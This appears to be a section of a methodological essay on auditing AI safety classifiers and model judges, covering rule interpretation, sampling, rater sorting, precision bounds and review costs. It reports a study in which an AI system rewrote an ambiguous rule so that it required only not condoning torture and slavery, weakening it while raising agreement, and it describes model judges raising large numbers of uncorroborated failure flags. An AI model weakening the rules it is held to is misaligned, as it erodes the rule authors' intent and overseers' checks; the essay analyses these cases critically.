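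Rewriting a rule can also produce agreement by weakening what it requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five models judged chatbot responses against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree on more than half of the responses. In a separate experiment, an AI system rewrote five ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement between 12 ways of reading them. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the rewrite only required that they not "promote or condone" them. Disagreement, measured by entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

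A response about gardening doesn't oppose torture, so readers could argue about whether it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. Most reviewers of the change didn't think it substantially altered the rule's meaning. Yet a chatbot that described slavery neutrally might break the original rule and satisfy the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intent.

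### Norms that nobody wrote down

Moderators and users may want a platform to enforce norms that its written rules leave out. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) argues that Reddit communities' stated rules rarely capture all the criteria their moderators apply. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) looks for unwritten norms in online health communities by comparing comments that members upvoted with those they downvoted. If a support group removes cheerful advice to "just think positive" without having a rule against it, a classifier that approves the advice follows the written policy but misses the group's unwritten norm.

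In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) tested how well the written rules predict moderators' decisions in 24 Reddit communities. They gave language models a comment, the community's description and its rules. The test set was balanced between approvals and removals, so guessing would give a macro-F1 (the average F1 for the two decisions) of about 0.5. Llama 70B scored only 0.61 on cases that moderators hadn't disputed and about 0.51 on cases that divided them. Newer models might do better, and the models didn't see the surrounding thread, so missing context explains some of the low scores. But the result should make an auditor cautious about treating a model's reading of the rules as the community's policy.

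In the same logs, about one in seven moderation actions belonged to a dispute, and in 87% of disputed cases a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. One bot applied a rule too literally when it removed a comment for the word "europoor", which matched a racism filter, although the writer was joking about being a European with little money. In such a case, human judgment corrects a clear mistake, and we need not assume that the policy was ambiguous.

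An auditor can treat a disagreement over an unwritten norm as a gap in the policy. If moderators enforce the norm consistently, the company can write it down and test the classifier against it. Until then, the auditor should record that the classifier followed the written policy and missed the community's practice, because a single label of "correct" or "wrong" would leave out one of those facts.

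### Discretion under rules

O'Herlihy and Català borrow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that rules have a "penumbra", a margin where more than one outcome is defensible. A ban on threats clearly covers "I will bomb your office tomorrow", while "you'll regret this" may fall in the margin. Rule writers may leave some margin deliberately, because a very specific rule is easier to evade and may fit new situations badly.

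Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, try to measure when discretion is proper. They study people who choose the better of two chatbot responses, and ask which response each of 21 principles favours. There are three possibilities:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so the rater has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** principles favour different responses, so the rater has to decide which matters more.
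- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response, so the principles give no guidance.

Human raters chose against a consensus of principles 28.9% of the time in one safety dataset and 14.4% in another. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That may be too harsh, because a single principle can count as a consensus when the other 20 support neither option, and the raters hadn't received these principles as instructions.

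GPT-4o decided which response each principle favoured, and its own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. On the first dataset, the figure was 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's rate is probably so low because it was also the judge. The same circularity threatens the Reddit study.

People disagree about where the margin begins, too. Majumdar and colleagues took posts on which two models had reached different decisions, each citing Bluesky's policy. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision the policy better supported. Their kappa was only 0.25, compared with 0.81 for labelling posts across the whole benchmark as safe or unsafe and by type of harm. The policy evidently settles most posts, but people can still disagree about which decision it supports on the disputed ones.

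Discretion still has limits. Courts must give reasons and follow precedent, and higher courts can overrule them. He et al. argue that AI systems governed by written principles lack comparable safeguards. Even when the policy's wording doesn't settle a case, a classifier should treat the same post the same way each time.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Checking verdicts against the policy makes most sense when the classifier was given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that interpret a developer's policy each time they classify something. *SingGuard* (2026) likewise requires its model to base each decision on the policy supplied at run time.

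Giving a classifier the policy doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. Majumdar and colleagues supplied Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard, a model trained on its own list of harms. Its F1 on random posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of the general model it was built from. (Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so these scores are imprecise.)

An auditor can test whether a classifier follows the written policy by changing the policy and keeping the content the same. If a new rule permits medical images of wounds, a classifier that follows the policy should stop flagging them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image classifiers often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. If a verdict stays the same after the relevant rule is reversed, that is strong evidence of model failure, even if raters disagree about whether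 the image is harmful.

Some systems also have to choose which policy applies. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first searches a tree of policies on topics such as privacy and cybersecurity, then classifies an AI agent's action under the one it selects. It chose the right path through the tree 93.1% of the time. When it chooses wrongly, its verdict may follow correctly from a policy that doesn't apply, so an auditor should check the choice of policy before the reasoning.

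## How can an auditor sort a classifier's errors?

Policy checks, repeated votes and raters' reasons each explain some of the mismatches between a classifier and its reference labels. To combine them, an auditor needs a sample that can reveal misses, ratings that don't depend on the classifier's output, and rules for what counts as evidence of each cause.

### Drawing the sample

An auditor who reviews only flagged items can estimate precision but not how many items the classifier missed. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its classifier flags 10,000 of them. The auditor draws 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations at random. Reviewers confirm 300 of the flags, which suggests about 6,000 correct flags a day. They also find 4 misses among the unflagged conversations, which suggests about 2,000 misses a day and a recall of about 75%.

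The 75% recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 4 misses. A 95% Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that works well with small counts, puts the share of misses between 0.08% and 0.51%. Recall could be anywhere from 54% to 89%, even if the figure of 6,000 correct flags is exact.

The auditor can do better by drawing more of the unflagged conversations from just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weighting each finding by the number of conversations it represents. The sample still has to include some of the lowest-scoring conversations, because a threat written in code words may score close to zero.

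Before anyone rates anything, the auditor should record the classifier's version and threshold, the full policy in force, and exactly what the classifier saw.

### Rating and rereading

Several raters label each item without seeing the classifier's verdict, the original label or each other's answers. The number of raters depends on the score the auditor wants, as explained earlier. In this round, raters see only the input the classifier received. They mark every label they find reasonable and quote the policy passage they relied on. The auditor gives them some items again weeks later to measure how often they contradict themselves.

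An item is disputed if the raters split or if most of them disagree with the reference label or the classifier. Raters read disputed items again with the whole thread and any other context the company can supply. They review their own answers before seeing the other raters' reasons, which are shown without names. The auditor should include a random sample of undisputed items in the same round, so that raters can't assume something is wrong with every item they see again.

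Two people who had no part in building the classifier then independently sort the items into four groups: clearly safe, clearly unsafe, contested for a stated reason, and undecided. They don't need the classifier's verdicts, because the groups describe the items themselves. The auditor adds the verdicts afterwards.

### From evidence to a verdict

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| With full context, careful raters agree with each other and disagree with the classifier | Model failure |
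| Careful raters agree with the classifier, and the original rater withdraws the label | Rater slip |
| Raters split on what the classifier saw but agree once they see the thread | Missing context |
| Raters split, and quote different readings of the same policy passage | Policy ambiguity |
| Raters read the policy the same way, repeat their answers and accept only one label each | Value pluralism |
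| The classifier's verdict changes when only neutral wording changes | Model failure, even if the item is contested |
| Raters gave no reasons, there are too few votes, or the two sorters disagree | Cannot be decided |

An error caused by missing context may still be the company's fault if the company could have passed the thread to the classifier and didn't. Users will see the same mistake whether or not we call it a model failure. An auditor can also use the policy to overrule the raters' votes, for example when most raters misapply a rule that clearly covers the item.

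Sorters need to be free to choose the last row. Otherwise they have to guess, and a developer's employees will probably guess in a different direction from a critic's.

### The SELFDOUBT audit

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), a study from outside safety, is a good example of how to report uncertain sorting. It tested whether a language model's answers are more reliable when its written reasoning contains no hedging words such as "maybe". Seven models gave 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. The reasoning contained no hedging words for 1,384 of those answers, and 1,330 of the 1,384 matched the answer keys.

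One annotator re-read the other 54. The annotator put 30 down to grading problems, such as a wrong answer key or a correct "false" marked wrong because the key had "False". Another 16 were ambiguous, including some where the benchmark distinguished between two overlapping types of translation error. Only 8 were plainly wrong answers. Pandey and colleagues then reported the result under three assumptions:

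| Treatment of the 54 mismatches | Errors | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the annotator sorted them | 8 | 99.42% | 98.86% to 99.71% |
| Every ambiguous item counts as an error | 24 | 98.27% | 97.32% to 98.89% |
| Original labels, no corrections | 54 | 96.10% | 94.94% to 97.00% |

Readers who distrust the annotator's view of the ambiguous items can use the middle row, and those who distrust the whole exercise can use the bottom row. I think Pandey and colleagues are right to treat the raw 96.10% as their main result and the corrected figure as secondary.

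The audit has weaknesses that a safety auditor should avoid. The annotator knew that none of the 54 answers matched the key, and nobody sorted them a second time. The annotator also considered the categories in a fixed order: grading problem, then ambiguity, then genuine error if neither applied. I think this order lowers the count of genuine errors when cases are hard to classify, although Pandey and colleagues argue that it inflates the count. An item counts as ambiguous if a reasonable expert could defend both answers, so the annotator excuses a doubtful case before considering whether it is an error.

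Nobody re-read the 1,330 answers marked correct either. If an auditor checked 200 of them at random and found no mistakes, the Wilson interval would still allow an error rate of up to 1.9%, or about 25 wrong answers among the 1,330. Precision could then be as low as 97.6%, even with all of the annotator's corrections.

The gap between the rows will probably be wider in safety audits. More than half of the 54 mismatches were grading problems, which other people can check against a textbook, but few disputes about whether a post is harmful can be settled that way.

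### Bounding the result

The same approach works for any audit with doubtful cases. Suppose the 500 flags in the earlier example include 300 clearly unsafe conversations, 120 clearly safe ones, 50 contested ones and 30 that the sorters couldn't decide. Precision is 60% if all 80 doubtful flags are wrong and 76% if all are right. These limits don't include sampling error. Extending the range to the lower end of the confidence interval around 60% and the upper end of the one around 76% gives 56% to 80%.

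That range may be too wide to be useful, so an auditor can also work out how many errors would have to be sorted wrongly to change the decision. If a company needed 98% precision from the SELFDOUBT rule, at least 20 of the 46 excused answers would have to be genuine errors for the rule to fall short. A second annotator could check in an afternoon whether that is plausible.

For two classifiers, the auditor can look for the point where the ranking reverses. In the running example, A has 20 errors on clear items and 45 mismatches on contested ones, while B has 35 and 10. If a share x of the contested mismatches are really model failures, the two tie when

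20 + 45x = 35 + 10x

which gives x = 43%. Below that A is better, and above it B is. (This assumes the same share for both classifiers, which the auditor should check.)

### Can models do the sorting?

Reading every disputed item with full context takes a lot of work, so auditors will want language models to help. But a majority vote among models is a poor substitute for the raters. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used the majority verdict of three model judges as the label for about 280,000 responses, although all three agreed on only about 22% of them. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. Some of the tasks may have offered more than two labels, which makes unanimity harder, but the majority labels still hide a great deal of disagreement.

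Overall agreement with human labels can also hide the failures that matter most. In a small pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge matched 72% of the author's safety-risk labels on 54 items. Always giving the most common label would have matched 80%. The judge matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk, even though its prompt described the behaviour expected on each item.

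*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a more useful measure, the critical-miss rate. This is the share of the strongest judge's critical or high cases that another judge rates low or passes. The smallest judge missed 44% of these cases and two larger ones missed about 10%. When the strongest judge ran a second time, it missed 4% of the cases it had first rated critical or high, so some of that 10% is probably noise from rerunning the audit. In a safety audit, careful human raters should supply the list of severe cases, because a weaker model may miss the same ones as the strongest judge.

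### Fewer flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had to sort its flags because its analysts couldn't read them all. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 model judges that check the tools' output for failures such as mishandling a student's crisis, getting facts wrong or cutting off mid-sentence. Over six months, the judges reported about 140,000 failures, and a second model failed to corroborate 94% of them. One upgrade to a judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the tools' accuracy hadn't dropped.

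The team made three changes:

- A response now fails only if up to five runs of the same judge all fail it. Cases on which the runs split go to a lower-priority list.
- Each type of failure has its own judge model, chosen by testing.
- Softer rubrics tell many of the judges to pass anything that is a judgment call, or to fail a response only if the problem dominates it.

On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The team also wrote 570 blatant failures to check that severe ones still reached the analysts, and the new judges caught all of them.

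The gain in precision is surely real, but its size is hard to judge. The team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original flags but read all 88 of the later ones by hand, so some of the 19 extra confirmed failures may have been present the first time. It also chose the new settings using the same benchmark on which it reports results. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were truncated or malformed responses, so the results are weak evidence about precision on student safety.

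The perfect score on blatant failures is also limited evidence. The team tested each judge on between 12 and 79 of them, and a judge that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The team had dropped borderline cases from this set, so it can't show what happened to the moderate failures.

Requiring every run of a judge to fail a response filters out contested cases much more than clear ones. If the runs are independent and each fails a contested response 60% of the time, three runs will all fail it 22% of the time and five runs 8% of the time. But the rule also misses some severe failures. If a single run catches a severe failure 95% of the time, three runs will all catch it only 86% of the time and five runs 77%. Rohlfs and colleagues accept these misses for a queue that helps them improve products, where a separate system alerts teachers in real time. They say the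 rule would be inappropriate for front-line moderation.

### Precision in live use

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The card covers offline tests, live use and trials by partner companies separately, and explains how to interpret precision in live use. Separating these settings matters because precision depends on how rare the material is and on what reviewers count as a confirmed flag.

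According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% of the flags would make precision about 1.9 times as high (1/0.52). This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, but we can't work out the actual precision from these ratios. It could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

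The partners' figures measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The remaining 28% at fal might include images that were already known, and a company may have good reasons not to ban the user behind a correct flag. The figures therefore don't show that the classifier was three times as precise at fal as at invideo AI.

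An auditor also can't tell from precision whom a classifier fails to protect. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and want it to investigate the causes. An auditor with lawful access could have specialists who don't know the classifier's decisions recheck a random sample of the misses from each group. If the specialists confirm the labels equally often in every group, label uncertainty can't explain the gap.

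### What to do with a contested item

Sorting past errors doesn't determine how the classifier should handle the next contested post. The classifier can abstain, pass the post to a person, or flag it because a miss would do too much harm.

SELFDOUBT includes a simple form of abstention that accepts answers with no hedging, then accepts others if the model's stated confidence is high enough relative to its unresolved doubts. At the default setting it accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were correct, about nine points better than accepting everything. By these figures, about 58% of the answers it held back were also correct. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question. At the same rate of abstention, a platform with a million posts a day would need another way to handle about 290,000 of them.

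Companies use models that need little compute to decide which content to examine more closely. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower reasoning model should assess. Google's Content Safety API assigns each image or video a priority for review, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that organisations that want OpenAI's new image classifier must have a way to review flagged content and report it. Content that the first stage clears never reaches the later stages, so an audit of the whole system has to sample that content too.

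Whether to send a post to a person depends on costs. Let a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost λ and a review cost r. If the post has a clear answer that a reviewer will find, and the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability q, then passing it costs λq on average and flagging it costs 1 − q. Review is cheapest when

r/λ < q < 1 − r

With λ = 10 and r = 0.2, that means every post with a probability between 2% and 80%.

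A reviewer is much less useful when people truly disagree. For the earlier post that 40% of raters call unsafe, the expected loss is 0.6 if it is flagged and 4 if it is passed (with λ = 10). A randomly chosen rater would flag it 40% of the time and pass it 60% of the time, for an average loss of 2.64 before counting the reviewer's pay, so it is better to flag the post without review. Contested posts should go to someone with more context or the authority to interpret the policy, who can record the decision for similar cases.

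When a miss would be severe, even a small minority of experts can justify a flag. As in the discussion of the error floor, the rule that minimizes expected loss is to flag when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 1/(1 + λ), where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 2 of 20 biologists think a request would help someone make a weapon. The Wilson interval for their share of the wider expert population is 3% to 30%. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9%, which falls inside the interval, so the votes don't settle whether to flag. If it is 50 times as bad, the cut-off is 2%, and the whole interval lies above it, which supports a flag. The auditor should first ask the two biologists to recheck their answers, since a single slip can decide the outcome at these levels. If both stand by their answers, the flag isn't an error, even though the other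 18 experts disagreed.

The severity of a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT's new warnings about abusive material come with a 24-hour pause, and that repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A company can reasonably show a warning on weaker evidence than it would need to report someone. It should set λ before the audit, as with the cutoff for response sets, and use a separate value for each harm and each action.
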